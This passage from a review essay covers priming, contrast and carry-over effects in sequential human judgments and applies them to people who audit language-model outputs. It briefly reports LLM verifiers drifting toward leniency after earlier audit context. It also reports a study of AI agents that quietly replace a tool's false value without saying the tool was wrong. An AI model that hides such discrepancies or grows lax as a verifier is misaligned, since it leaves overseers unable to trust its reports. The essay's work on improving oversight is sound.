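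On average, a radiologist's answer shifted 13% of the way towards the previous lesion. This happened only when the two lesions were similar and appeared in nearby places, and the effect faded within one or two images. Untrained students showed much the same effect. A tendency to repeat the last answer would not depend on similarity and location, so Manassi and colleagues attribute the shift to perception.

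However, the radiologists were reporting a shape and didn't have to decide whether a lesion was present or dangerous. The same is true of a follow-up with more realistic images. Ren, Canas-Bajo and colleagues (2023), in *Serial dependence in perception across naturalistic generative adversarial network-generated mammogram*, used a neural network to generate a circle of 147 mammograms that changed gradually from one to the next. They asked 80 people without medical training to find the image they had just seen. The answers shifted by 2.8 steps towards the previous image and 1.4 steps towards the one before that, with no effect from three images back. These shifts were small compared with the average error of about 17 steps.

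*Serial Dependence in Dermatological Judgments* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 756,000 actual diagnoses, in which 1,137 users of an app judged skin lesions as benign or malignant and received feedback after each judgment. When the previous lesion was moderately similar in how malignant it looked, d′ fell by up to 0.20 from an overall value of 1.46, and errors rose by up to 4.1 percentage points. The effect shrank steadily over the next few images and had mostly gone by the fourth.

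A drop in d′ doesn't have to mean that people saw less clearly, as Huber pointed out about primed words. If the previous lesion shifted people's impressions or their threshold by half a standard deviation, up on half the trials and down on the rest, pooling the trials would lower a d′ of 1.46 to about 1.29. When the researchers measured similarity with a computer vision model instead, d′ did not differ significantly between similar and dissimilar pairs, but c did. Neither analysis gives any sign that a similar recent case made people more accurate.

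### Missed second targets and misleading look-alikes

Finding one target can also make a person miss another in the same image. Radiologists call this "satisfaction of search", because the original explanation was that readers felt satisfied with their first finding and stopped looking. Many psychologists now prefer the term "subsequent search misses", because people often keep looking and still miss the second target. They may be looking for more targets like the first, or the first may still be occupying their attention.

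A reviewer could make the same mistake in a long transcript that contains both an invented citation and a leaked password, finding the citation but missing the password. If she only has to flag the transcript or pass it, the miss does no harm, because she has already flagged the transcript. If she has to record every kind of failure, her notes will make leaked passwords look rarer than they are. The same problem affects the earlier suggestion that reviewers name each kind of failure they find so that an experimenter can measure d′ separately for each.

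A recent case can lead a doctor to misdiagnose a similar one in a different patient. In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy among internal medicine residents* (Mamede et al., 2010), 36 junior doctors read written cases with a diagnosis attached and judged how likely each diagnosis was to be right. They then diagnosed new cases, some of which resembled the earlier ones but had a different cause. The second-year doctors, but not the first-years, did worse on these look-alikes than on the other new cases, apparently because the recent disease came to mind too easily.

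The doctors had to give one main diagnosis, so choosing the disease they had recently encountered meant missing the correct one. A reviewer who must assign each failure to a single category has the same constraint, and may label a misquoted but real article as another invented citation. Mamede and colleagues later had the doctors review the cases again and list the findings for and against each diagnosis, which corrected some of the errors. This suggests an easy precaution for reviewers. Whenever a label matches the last one they gave, they could write down what in the output supports it and what counts against it.

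## Records of professional decisions made in sequence

The doctors in Mamede's experiment read written cases. Hospital records can show whether a recent case also changes what doctors do with real patients. Researchers have studied similar records of decisions by judges, interviewers and baseball umpires.

### Emergency doctors and blood clots

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung. It can kill, but one of its main symptoms, shortness of breath, has many causes that are more common. Doctors test for it with a D-dimer blood test, a CT scan of the chest, or both. In *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, Ly (2021) studied whether doctors test more patients for an embolism after diagnosing a patient with one. He used records of 416,720 visits for shortness of breath, handled by 7,370 doctors at 104 US Veterans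 Affairs hospitals. The doctors tested 9.0% of these patients and diagnosed an embolism in 1.2%.

Ly compared each doctor's testing before and after a diagnosis, adjusting for patients' pulse rate, recent surgery, cancer and other risk factors. In the ten days after diagnosing an embolism, doctors tested 1.4 percentage points more of their patients than in the ten days before (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3), a rise of about 15% relative to the average rate. He found no significant change in the following fifty days, but the estimates for that period were too imprecise to rule out a continued rise of 1.4 points.

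Ten days is much longer than most of the laboratory effects lasted, but it may cover very few similar cases. The average doctor in the sample saw 56.5 patients with shortness of breath in 2.5 years, or about one every 16 days. The change was also small. If doctors' suspicions about all these patients followed a single bell curve, the threshold would have to drop by only 0.08 standard deviations to raise the rate from 9.0% to 10.4%, compared with 0.5 in the earlier worked example.

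The rise seems to have been specific to embolism. Doctors did not test significantly more patients for embolism after diagnosing a collapsed lung. They also did not order significantly more thyroid tests or hand X-rays after diagnosing an embolism. The age, sex, race and measurable risk of their patients did not change noticeably either. Fear of lawsuits is an unlikely explanation, because patients cannot sue Veterans Affairs doctors for malpractice in civil court.

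Ly could not determine whether the extra tests were wasteful or whether the doctors had been testing too few patients before. Yield, the share of tests that find an embolism, should fall if doctors start testing people who don't need it, but the study's design distorts this measure. Each comparison is built around a diagnosis, and the period before it contains no embolisms by definition, so its yield is zero. Afterwards, doctors find embolisms at about their usual rate, roughly 13 per 100 tests, so the yield rises even if their judgment has not changed.

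The same feature may have inflated the main result. Nearly every patient with a diagnosed embolism must have had a test, and without those patients the share tested would be about 7.9% instead of 9.0%. Testing would therefore be about 1.1 points lower in a period with no embolisms than in an ordinary one, a gap equal to most of the 1.4-point rise. The checks on collapsed lungs and unrelated tests would not reveal this, because it affects only embolism tests around an embolism diagnosis. A real effect should fade over the 60 days, whereas this artefact should stay constant. The average rise over the 60 days was 0.9 points, somewhat less than in the first ten, but the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish a real effect from the artefact.

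### Judges, loan officers and umpires

Other records show the opposite effect, in which people become less likely to say "yes" just after saying it. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue found this in three settings in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016). The first was US immigration courts, where they analysed 150,357 asylum decisions. The courts assign cases to judges at random and the judges take them in order of arrival, so a weak case should be no more likely after a strong one.

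Judges granted asylum in 29% of cases, and were 0.5 points less likely to grant it if they had granted the previous case. The effect grew to 3.3 points after the researchers left out judges who nearly always decided the same way and looked only at similar cases on the same day. (Similar here meant that both applicants had applied on their own initiative, or that both had applied after the authorities caught them.)

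The second setting was an experiment in India where experienced loan officers judged old loan applications in batches of six. Officers who earned the same for approving a good loan or a bad one were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application after approving the previous one. When their pay depended on accuracy, the effect was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

Umpires decide whether a pitch the batter didn't swing at passed through the strike zone defined by the rules. Chen and colleagues used camera tracking data on about 1.5 million such pitches to compare calls on pitches that went to the same place. Umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had called the previous pitch a strike. Green and Daniels (2014), in *What Does it Take to Call a Strike?*, also found umpires reluctant to call two strikes in a row. In Chen's data, the effect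 was 10 to 15 times larger for pitches near the edge of the zone than for obvious ones. Either a slightly higher threshold for calling a strike or a slight shift in where the umpire saw the ball would produce this pattern, since both would change only close calls.

Chen and colleagues think the most likely cause is the gambler's fallacy, in which people underestimate how often streaks occur by chance. A judge who usually grants three cases in ten may act as if every ten cases contained exactly three that deserved to be granted. She would then expect two of the remaining nine to be deserving (22%) if she had granted the first, and three (33%) if she had denied it.

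Contrast could also explain the results, because an average case may look weak after a strong one. If so, the strength of the previous case should affect the next decision, as well as the decision on that case. For judges and loan officers, only the previous decision reliably predicted the next one. This favours the gambler's fallacy as the explanation, but the researchers had only rough measures of each case's strength and could not rule out contrast.

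Judges who had granted one of their last two cases were less likely to grant the next one if the grant was the more recent decision. A quota, even a self-imposed one, would also make people alternate, but under a quota only the number of recent grants should matter, not their order.

The loan experiment had something like a hidden quota. In about 85% of sessions, four of the six loans were good and two were bad, so the next loan had a 60% chance of being good after a good one and an 80% chance after a bad one. Nobody told the officers this, and those with the most to gain from working it out alternated less. Still, an audit team that plants exactly two failures in every batch would create the same pattern, and a reviewer who noticed it would have good reason to look less carefully after finding the second.

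### Interviews and online ratings

Contrast better explains what happens in interviews. Radbruch and Schiprowski (2024), in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, studied about 29,000 interviews for a German study grant and 8,000 for jobs at a consulting company. Neither process had a daily quota, and the order of candidates was close to random. If the previous candidate got a "yes", the next one's chance of a "yes" fell by about 6 percentage points for the grant, where the average was 37%, and by 13 for the jobs, where it was 31%. The fall for the jobs is equivalent to raising the threshold by nearly 0.4 standard deviations.

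Two other people assessed each candidate independently, and Radbruch and Schiprowski used these assessments to measure quality. The better the previous candidate was by this measure, the lower the next one's rating. An audit team could use the same method if several reviewers read the same outputs in different orders, although an output would count as clean if they all missed its failure.

In the grant interviews, the effect was about half as large when the gap between interviews was an hour or more, and close to zero when the gap was overnight. It was stronger when the two candidates were alike in characteristics such as gender and field of study. It weakened as interviewers saw more candidates, from about 10 points near the start of a series of twelve to about 3 points at the end, but experience from earlier workshops made no difference. The grant programme tried to solve the problem by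 informing its interviewers, but this did not work.

Radbruch and Schiprowski's explanation is that interviewers compare each candidate with a standard drawn from memory, in which recent and similar candidates count most. Reviewers might do the same when they grade how bad an output is. *Decision contamination in the wild* (Vinson, Dale and Jones, 2019) describes a 1968 demonstration in which people rated poisoning a neighbour's barking dog as more evil after considering the theft of a hotel towel than after considering the use of guns on striking workers.

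Vinson and colleagues looked for contrast in 2.2 million Yelp reviews of businesses and 4.2 million Amazon reviews of films and television. People tended to rate things below their own average after giving a high rating, and above it after giving a low one. The effect was small and faded over the next seven reviews. The researchers point out that it might not be a bias in judgment, since someone who has had a terrible meal may choose the next restaurant more carefully.

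Their calculation may also have created some of the contrast, because the average they compared ratings with included the previous rating. If someone has written only two reviews, giving five stars and then three, the second rating is two stars below average only because the first rating is the average. The Yelp users in the data had written about four reviews each, so this could matter a lot. The effect disappeared when the researchers shuffled each person's reviews, but shuffling can pair a rating with itself, which would cancel the artefact.

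### What determines the direction

The effects in the court and interview records were stronger when successive cases were similar or close in time, but that doesn't explain why doctors' decisions moved towards the last case while the other groups' decisions moved away from it. The type of task explains part of the difference. The doctors were looking for one particular danger, and a recent embolism could make another seem more likely. Interviewers were comparing candidates, so a strong one made the next look worse. This doesn't explain why umpires tend to alternate their calls, since they apply a fixed rule to a yes-or-no question, much as a reviewer applies a content policy.

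How often people expect to say "yes" may also matter. Umpires call about 30% of these pitches strikes, so they may have a sense of the usual mix and expect a ball after a strike. A doctor who finds an embolism in about one patient in 80 has no such pattern to expect, and a new case may mainly remind her that embolisms happen. In the asylum data, judges who granted nearly all or nearly none of their cases showed almost no alternation. By this reasoning, a flagged example should make reviewers more ready to flag when failures are rare, and might make them less ready when half the queue is failures. But this is a guess based on a few settings that differ in many other ways.

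Another difference is that the doctors were deciding whether to investigate further, while the judges, interviewers and umpires were giving verdicts. An unnecessary test costs money and may carry some risk, but its result can correct the doctor's suspicion, just as looking up a citation can correct a reviewer's. After catching an invented citation, a reviewer might therefore look up more citations than usual but flag fewer of the doubtful answers she cannot check, because they seem minor compared with the invented citation.

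### Cases that nobody checks

Records like these can show how large an effect is, how long it lasts and which decisions it affects. Most can't show whether d′ changed, because that requires knowing the truth about the cases people passed over.

Suppose doctors see 1,000 patients, test 90 and find 12 embolisms, roughly the rates in Ly's data. If 3 of the 910 untested patients also had an embolism, the doctors tested 80% of the patients who had one (the hit rate), and their d′ was about 2.25. If 12 of the untested patients had one, the hit rate was 50% and d′ was about 1.4. The false-alarm rate, the share of patients without an embolism who were tested, is about 8% either way. The records therefore give a good estimate of the false-alarm rate but almost no information about the hit rate.

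In the loan experiment, the researchers counted a loan as bad if the borrower had defaulted or if the bank had originally refused it. A borrower whom the bank refused never had a chance to repay, so an officer who approved that application may have been right and still been marked wrong. By this scoring, officers approved 78% of good loans and 62% of bad ones, for a d′ of only 0.47. The asylum data have a worse version of this problem, since they don't show whether any individual decision was right. The umpires' records avoid it because cameras tracked every pitch, whatever the umpire called. Researchers could use these records to calculate d′ separately for calls after a strike and calls after a ball.

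An audit has the same gap if a second person checks only the outputs that the first reviewer flagged. The team could also check a random sample of the outputs she passed, but the sample would need to be large. In the first worked example, the reviewer with a threshold of 1.5 passed about 920 outputs, including about 6 failures. A random sample of 100 of these would include no failures about half the time.

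Another approach is to check whether extra tests or flags lead to any action. *Heuristic thinking in the workplace* found that primary-care doctors ordered more tests for unfamiliar patients just after a birthday such as their 50th or 60th. If those tests were useful, they should have changed what happened next, but return visits, antibiotic prescriptions and referrals over the following 60 days showed no obvious jump at these birthdays. This suggests that the extra tests made little difference. An audit team could similarly compare how often developers fix something after a flag that closely followed another flag and after one that did not. That would show whether the extra flags were useful, but not how many failures the reviewer had missed.

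## Studies of annotators and reviewers of machine output

The most direct test of how a flagged example affects reviewers would have people review a language model's outputs, some preceded by a failure and others by a clean output, and count both hits and false alarms. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Several studies of annotators and of people checking machine output are similar enough to be useful, but each lacks an important part of this design.

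Old labelling records can't easily fill the gap. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, data sets where people choose between two model responses usually include the prompt, the responses and the choice, often with the time and sometimes with an ID for the rater. They usually don't include what the rater read earlier, how long she had been working or when she took a break. With times and IDs, a researcher could put one rater's labels back in order, but still wouldn't know what she had read for other projects in between.

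An experiment similar to the missing one has been run on language models acting as reviewers. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) gave models either a record of an earlier audit and repair or filler text of the same length before they checked new work. The earlier audit lowered false alarms in all 15 combinations of model and wording. On the model that allowed the cleanest comparison, an audit that had reported an error lowered them further. The paper also reports d′ and c, and attributes the change to a more lenient threshold. A lowered threshold for flagging would have raised false alarms instead. Language models may not behave like people here, but the same design, including the filler text, would work with human reviewers.

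### Carry-over between labels

The closest study of human annotators concerns crowdworkers who labelled text. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether a worker's label for one item depended on the label she had given the item before. Their formula was

label = β0 + β1 × previous label + β2 × expert label + noise

For yes-or-no tasks, they used a version that predicts the log odds of a "yes". If workers judge each item only on its merits, β1 is zero. A positive β1 means workers tend to repeat their last label, and a negative one means they tend to alternate. The formula needs the expert label because similar items sometimes come in a row, and a worker who labels them alike is correct.

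In one yes-or-no task, workers read two sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first. In the other, they judged which of two events happened first. Among workers who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, β1 was −0.17 in the first task and −0.57 in the second. If a worker were otherwise equally likely to give either label on an item, her chance of repeating her previous label would be about 48% in the first task and 43% in the second.

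The effect was not significant in either task when Mathur and colleagues included all workers, possibly because some gave every item the same label to finish quickly. Dropping those workers removes the longest streaks and could by itself create a little alternation, but the workers chosen for their accuracy alternated too. Neither task involved looking for a rare fault, so the result fits the earlier guess that people alternate when they expect a mixture of answers, as umpires do.

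Carry-over went in the opposite direction when workers rated machine translations, the only machine output in the study. They used a 100-point scale to rate how much of the original meaning each translation kept. For good workers, β1 was 0.030, meaning that a score one standard deviation higher raised the next score by 0.03 standard deviations. For workers whose scores had failed the quality checks, β1 was 0.192. Among the good workers, β1 fell from 0.044 in the first third of a set of 100 translations to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they were still learning to use the scale at the start. It did not decline among the workers who failed the checks.

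These small coefficients may not capture the whole effect. Translations that followed a high-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one, whereas a coefficient of 0.03 would produce a gap of only about 0.07. The larger gap may overstate the effect, because the comparison didn't adjust for the quality of the second translation. But the coefficient may also be too small, because Mathur and colleagues had no expert scores for the translations and used the good workers' average instead. Those workers had all read the translations in the same order, so their average already contained some of the carry-over.

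A positive β1 also doesn't prove that one item influenced the next. A worker who is generous for ten minutes and strict for the next ten will give similar scores in a row, whatever she has just read.

### Why carry-over doesn't measure d′

In the formula, the previous label adds the same amount, β1, whether the expert label is "yes" or "no". β2 measures the worker's sensitivity, her ability to tell the two apart, and has a single value for the whole data set. The regression therefore assumes that her sensitivity is the same whatever the previous label was, and can't show whether it changed.

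Suppose half the outputs in a queue are failures and that, after passing an output, a reviewer flags 70% of failures and 20% of clean outputs. The table shows three ways flagging an output could change her next judgment.

| Situation | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of outputs flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After passing an output | 70% | 20% | 45% | 1.37 |
| After a flag, lower threshold | 76% | 26% | 51% | 1.35 |
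| After a flag, better sensitivity | 82% | 20% | 51% | 1.76 |
| After a flag, only more false alarms | 70% | 32% | 51% | 0.99 |

She flags 51% of outputs instead of 45%, and the regression gives a β1 of roughly 0.3, whether her d′ stayed the same, rose by 0.4 or fell by almost as much.

A researcher could fix this by adding a term that multiplies the reviewer's previous label by the expert label for the current output, which would show whether she separates failures from clean outputs better after a flag. Sorting her judgments by the expert's label for the previous output, instead of her own, would be better still. She may have flagged that output because she was already suspicious, but in a random order only chance decides which outputs follow a failure. Mathur and colleagues had expert labels for both yes-or-no tasks, so someone could try this with the data they used.

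### Drift and contrast

Annotators' standards can also drift over a batch. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) analysed how 908 people labelled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language in batches of 50. Annotators were 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. They called about 30% of tweets hateful and almost 60% offensive at the start of a batch, so the declines are equivalent to raising the threshold for applying each label by about 0.1 standard deviations.

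Priming by the previous tweet can't easily explain a steady decline, because in a random order the tenth tweet is as likely as the fortieth to follow an offensive one. But contrast could build up, with tweets seeming milder as the annotator reads a growing number of offensive ones. Fatigue would have the same effect if tired annotators choose the label that needs less thought.

Beck and colleagues could not separate these explanations. They randomized the order of the tweets, but everyone who labelled a batch saw the same order, so no tweet appeared early for one annotator and late for another. They consider fatigue or boredom plausible, and concede that the later tweets may have been milder by chance. The analysis also doesn't compare the labels with correct answers, so the later labels could be more or less accurate than the earlier ones. Other features of the task mattered more than position.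 In an earlier study by the same group, asking the two questions on separate screens instead of on the same screen changed the rates by five to seven percentage points.

One annotator has described a possible contrast effect in her own ratings. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts had three people rate 1,000 texts in random order from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). Four months later, two of them rated 250 of the texts again, mostly ones on which the three had disagreed. In an interview afterwards, one said that after several subjective texts in a row, she might have looked for signs of objectivity and rated the next texts as more objective than she otherwise would have. This is one person's impression, and she could have been wrong about the cause. But the two annotators' second ratings correlated with their own first ratings at only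 0.58 and 0.42, so something other than the texts had a large influence on their scores.

Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022), in *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, found signs of similar contrast in graduate admissions and in crowdworkers' judgments of product reviews. The longer an admissions reviewer had gone without accepting anyone, the more often her next acceptance was doubtful according to a statistical model that ignored the order of applicants. In an experiment on product reviews, an algorithm chose the next item based on the person's recent decisions, which raised agreement with the correct answers by 7%. An audit team would struggle to copy this method because the algorithm needs a good guess about each item before anyone has reviewed it. A team with such guesses might benefit more from using them to choose which outputs people read.

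### Advice, warnings and feedback

Simple help with spotting fakes may do little to improve accuracy. In *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022) had 280 people judge whether each of 20 faces was real or AI-generated. One group worked without help, and three others each got a simple intervention meant to improve detection. People were right 62% of the time, and none of the interventions significantly improved accuracy. Accuracy alone can't show whether the help changed people's threshold for saying "fake". Because about half the faces were fake, help that only made people readier to say "fake" could have added roughly as many false alarms as hits and left accuracy about the same.

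A warning was more useful in an experiment with text. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, asked 419 people to rate the accuracy of answers that were genuine or contained minor or major hallucinations. A warning about possible inaccuracies helped people detect the hallucinations without significantly lowering their ratings of the genuine answers. This looks more like better discrimination than a lower threshold for judging an answer inaccurate. However, a small loss of trust in the genuine answers might not have reached statistical significance, and people may have found many of those answers so plausible that a little extra suspicion made no difference. Unlike a flagged example, a general warning also doesn't direct attention to one kind of failure.

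In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues told people the right answer after every judgment. The 110 participants judged 40 videos from each of two collections, half of them deepfakes, and then judged the same videos again in a new order. Accuracy rose from 63% to 68% for one collection and from 60% to 68% for the other. The false-alarm rate did not change, so the share of fakes that people missed must have fallen by about 9 percentage points in the first collection and 17 in the second.

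The apparent rise in d′ could come from people remembering which videos were fake. But memory alone should also have reduced false alarms, since the feedback identified the real videos too. Perhaps people remembered some answers and also became more willing to say "fake", and the two effects cancelled out on the real videos. A test with new videos would show how much of the improvement was due to memory.

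Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested people on items they hadn't seen before, in a working annotation system. Their 290 participants used an app to look for blast cells, a possible sign of leukaemia, in images of blood cells. Two thirds of the images came without feedback, and 20% of these showed blasts. For the other third, the app gave the correct answer after each judgment, and either 20% or 50% showed blasts. Images that the app revealed to be blasts therefore made up about one in six of all images in the 50% condition, compared with one in fifteen in the 20% condition.

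With more confirmed blasts, people missed fewer of the others and raised more false alarms. With the lower share, they missed 35–40% of the blasts and wrongly reported 10–15% of the other cells, which implies a d′ of about 1.5. Epping and colleagues' result is consistent with a lower threshold for reporting a blast, but they report error rates instead of d′, so sensitivity may also have changed.

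The participants also had an incentive to lower their threshold for reporting a blast. Prizes depended only on the images with feedback, so when half of those showed blasts, reporting more blasts improved the chance of winning. Reviewers whose employer scores them on planted failures would have the same incentive. A researcher could isolate the effect of a recent example by comparing responses to images that came just after a confirmed blast with responses to images that came just after a confirmed normal cell. The app's records should allow this because it showed the images in random order.

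### Checking an AI's suggestions

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) came close to the missing experiment, with a much larger sample. They asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand to control the errors. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. The next seven, four wrong and three correct, were the same for everyone and appeared in random order.

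The early errors made no meaningful difference. People who had seen three wrong figures went on to reject slightly more correct ones, but this could have been chance. With almost 1,400 people in each group, a change of about three percentage points in either hits or false alarms should usually have been detectable. A lasting shift as large as those in the burst experiments would have been clear.

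The analysis could still have missed a brief effect because it averages over all seven later figures. A seven-point rise that lasted for only three of them would appear as a three-point rise. Also, no one told participants that the early figures were wrong, so those who missed the errors had no flagged example to influence them. The errors were often hard to notice. Participants caught 82% of misspelled numbers, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a company's emissions.

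Effort and attitude had more influence. Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, as people with a higher threshold for rejection would. A review tool that requires a written justification for every flag, but not for every pass, could have the same effect.

People with a less favourable attitude to AI caught more errors, rejected more correct figures and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues take this as evidence that sceptics are better at detecting errors, but a lower threshold for rejecting figures could also explain it, because four of the seven figures were wrong. If a sceptic's hit rate were 67% instead of 60% and her false-alarm rate were 32% instead of 25%, she would be about one percentage point more accurate in this task, but nearly seven points less accurate in a queue where 2%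 of outputs were failures.

The evidence on checking is less encouraging than the earlier example of looking up a citation. In *Confirmation Bias*, a study of human oversight, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right, saw GPT-4's answer, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and its accuracy was 75%.

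After their research, people became more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped a little. But their final accuracy was 73–74%, no better than if they had accepted every answer. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as support.

Checking doesn't always correct what a reviewer already believes. Recchia and colleagues studied excessive trust, but a reviewer who has just flagged an invented citation could make the opposite mistake and treat a failed search as proof that the next reference is invented too. This mistake is less likely when a search is conclusive, as it is for most journal articles, than when the reviewer has to interpret a legal rule.

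An interface can also move the threshold without visibly changing performance. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people decide whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Recommendations lowered the threshold, c, by 0.19 to 0.34 compared with working alone, depending on what came with them. The type of support had no significant overall effect on d′ or accuracy. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but knowing more did not affect their threshold.

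A hit in this experiment meant finding a theme, not catching an AI error, so a lower c doesn't mean that people became more willing to flag bad recommendations. Each person also did only ten practice trials and ten test trials, too few to estimate individual d′ or c reliably, although the group averages are more informative. Participants who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, lowered their thresholds between practice and test, while those who worked unaided or had only the tools did not. So if a review tool displays automated verdicts, a team that measures a shift over a session can't assume that earlier outputs caused it.

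### Queues filtered by a model

Many reviewers never see a random sample of outputs. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) proposes using a language model to filter queues of mostly harmless content, so that people spend their time on likely violations. It also suggests having a model and a person rate the same content and sending their disagreements to more people, which would create a queue of mostly difficult cases.

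Filtering can greatly raise the share of violations among the items reviewers see. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) used a classifier to select Reddit comments for human annotators, who confirmed about 20% as violations. In a sample of 400 comments that scored below the classifier's cut-off, the annotators found violations in only about 1.25%.

Filters for model outputs can flag an even more varied mix of cases. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts audited 606 cases in which an automated verifier had objected to an answer. They confirmed 284 (47%) as hallucinations and attributed 235 to verifier errors. Most of the others were differences between sources or guideline versions.

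A lower threshold makes sense in such a queue. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are failures, and a filter selects 90% of the failures and 7% of the clean outputs. The reviewer then sees 18 failures among about 87 outputs, a prevalence of 21%. If her d′ is 2 and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, her best threshold falls from 1.45 without the filter to about 0.17 with it. The higher prevalence across the whole queue justifies the lower threshold, so she should use it from the first output on, regardless of what she last flagged.

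This calculation assumes that the filter hasn't made the task harder, but the filter removes the obviously clean outputs and keeps those that resemble failures, so the reviewer's d′ will usually be lower than in the full set. The failures can also be subtle. In the cardiology audit, the most common were wrong numerical cut-offs, followed by recommendations that were too strong or too weak. A reviewer who has just flagged a wrong cut-off may become suspicious of every number in the next answer, including correct ones that the verifier had misjudged.

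The audit also suggests a way to tell reviewers how likely a flagged item is to contain a hallucination. The experts confirmed a hallucination in 56% of the items that the verifier flagged in all four set-ups, compared with 26% of those it flagged in only one. A team could group its queue by this count and show reviewers the past rate for each group. The rates would have to come from earlier audits, and displaying them might anchor reviewers on the verifier's verdict, so the team should first test this on outputs with known answers.

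A reviewer who moves from the filtered queue to a sample of what the filter rejected will flag too many clean outputs if she keeps the same threshold. At a threshold of 0.17, she would flag about 170 clean outputs in a sample of 400 with 5 failures, compared with about 18 at the best threshold for that sample. Real annotators seem to raise far fewer false alarms. In the Reddit study, they called only about 1.25% of the rejected comments violations, so their false-alarm rate there can't have been higher than that. But they were applying rules about antisocial behaviour, and a vaguer category could allow a larger shift.

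Mixing flagged and unflagged items in one queue avoids a sudden change in prevalence. For *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), two annotators judged 60 events in which an AI agent had received a false value from a tool. They looked for "quiet replacements", where the agent later used the true value without repeating the tool call or saying that the tool was wrong. An automated detector had flagged 30 of the events but not the other 30. The researchers shuffled the events and hid the flags so that the annotators could not anchor on the detector's verdicts.

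The annotators could still influence one important result, the estimate of the detector's hit rate. The 30 unflagged events stood for 2,148 in the full data, so each counted for about 72, while each flagged event counted for 34. If an annotator confirms 24 of the flagged events and finds no quiet replacements among the unflagged ones, the estimated hit rate is 100%. If a lower threshold makes her wrongly report three of the unflagged events, the estimate drops to 79%, and the team will conclude that its detector misses a fifth of the failures.

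In the actual study, disagreement over the definition was a more obvious problem than the order of the events. One annotator reported ten quiet replacements that the detector had missed, but in eight of them the agent had repeated the tool call, which the definition excluded. The other annotator rejected all eight. The two agreed on whether an event was a quiet replacement in only 24 of 42 cases, barely more often than chance. This much disagreement would make it very hard to detect an effect of the previous item as small as the ones Mathur and colleagues measured.

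## How several reviewers come to miss the same failures

Many audit teams have two people review each output so that one can catch what the other misses. How much the second person adds depends on whether the two tend to miss the same failures. If each misses a share q of the failures, the share that both miss is

q² + ρq(1 − q)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. When ρ is 0, their misses are independent, and the fraction of failures that both miss is q². When ρ is 1, they miss the same failures, so the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

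Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of failures. Both will miss 9% if their errors are independent, and 19.5% if the correlation between their errors is 0.5. In a batch of 1,000 outputs with 20 failures, a second reviewer who reads all 1,000 would find about four failures that the first had missed in the independent case, but only about two in the correlated case.

The less favourable case is close to what happens in Dutch breast screening. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed up 99,013 mammograms, each read by two radiologists who didn't know each other's verdict. Within about two years, 866 of the women were diagnosed with cancer. The first radiologist had missed 29% of these cancers, and both had missed 19%. If the second radiologist also missed 29%, ρ was about 0.54.

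This correlation doesn't require priming, because readers tend to miss the same hard-to-see cancers. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for English readers who also worked independently. Among 5,577 women with cancer who had attended screening before, the first reader passed over 50%, the second 48%, and both 44%. If their errors had been independent, both would have passed over 24%, so ρ was about 0.80. But these figures include cancers that doctors found only at the next screening, usually three years later, and many of these may have been invisible when the readers looked. If 2,000 of the 2,464 cancers that both readers passed over were invisible, ρ for the rest would be about 0.54, the same as in the Dutch data.

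### Reviewers who have seen the same example

Priming can add to this correlation. The reviewer described earlier has separate detectors for invented citations (kind A) and dosage errors (kind B), and must keep her false-alarm rate at 4.5%. After seeing an example of kind A, she misses 40% of invented citations and 69% of dosage errors, instead of 49% of each. The table shows the results when two such reviewers read the same outputs, half the failures are of each kind, and the reviewers' errors on failures of the same kind are independent.

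| Examples the reviewers have seen | Both miss, kind A | Both miss, kind B | Both miss, all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| One has seen A, the other B | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Both have seen A | 16% | 47% | 32% |

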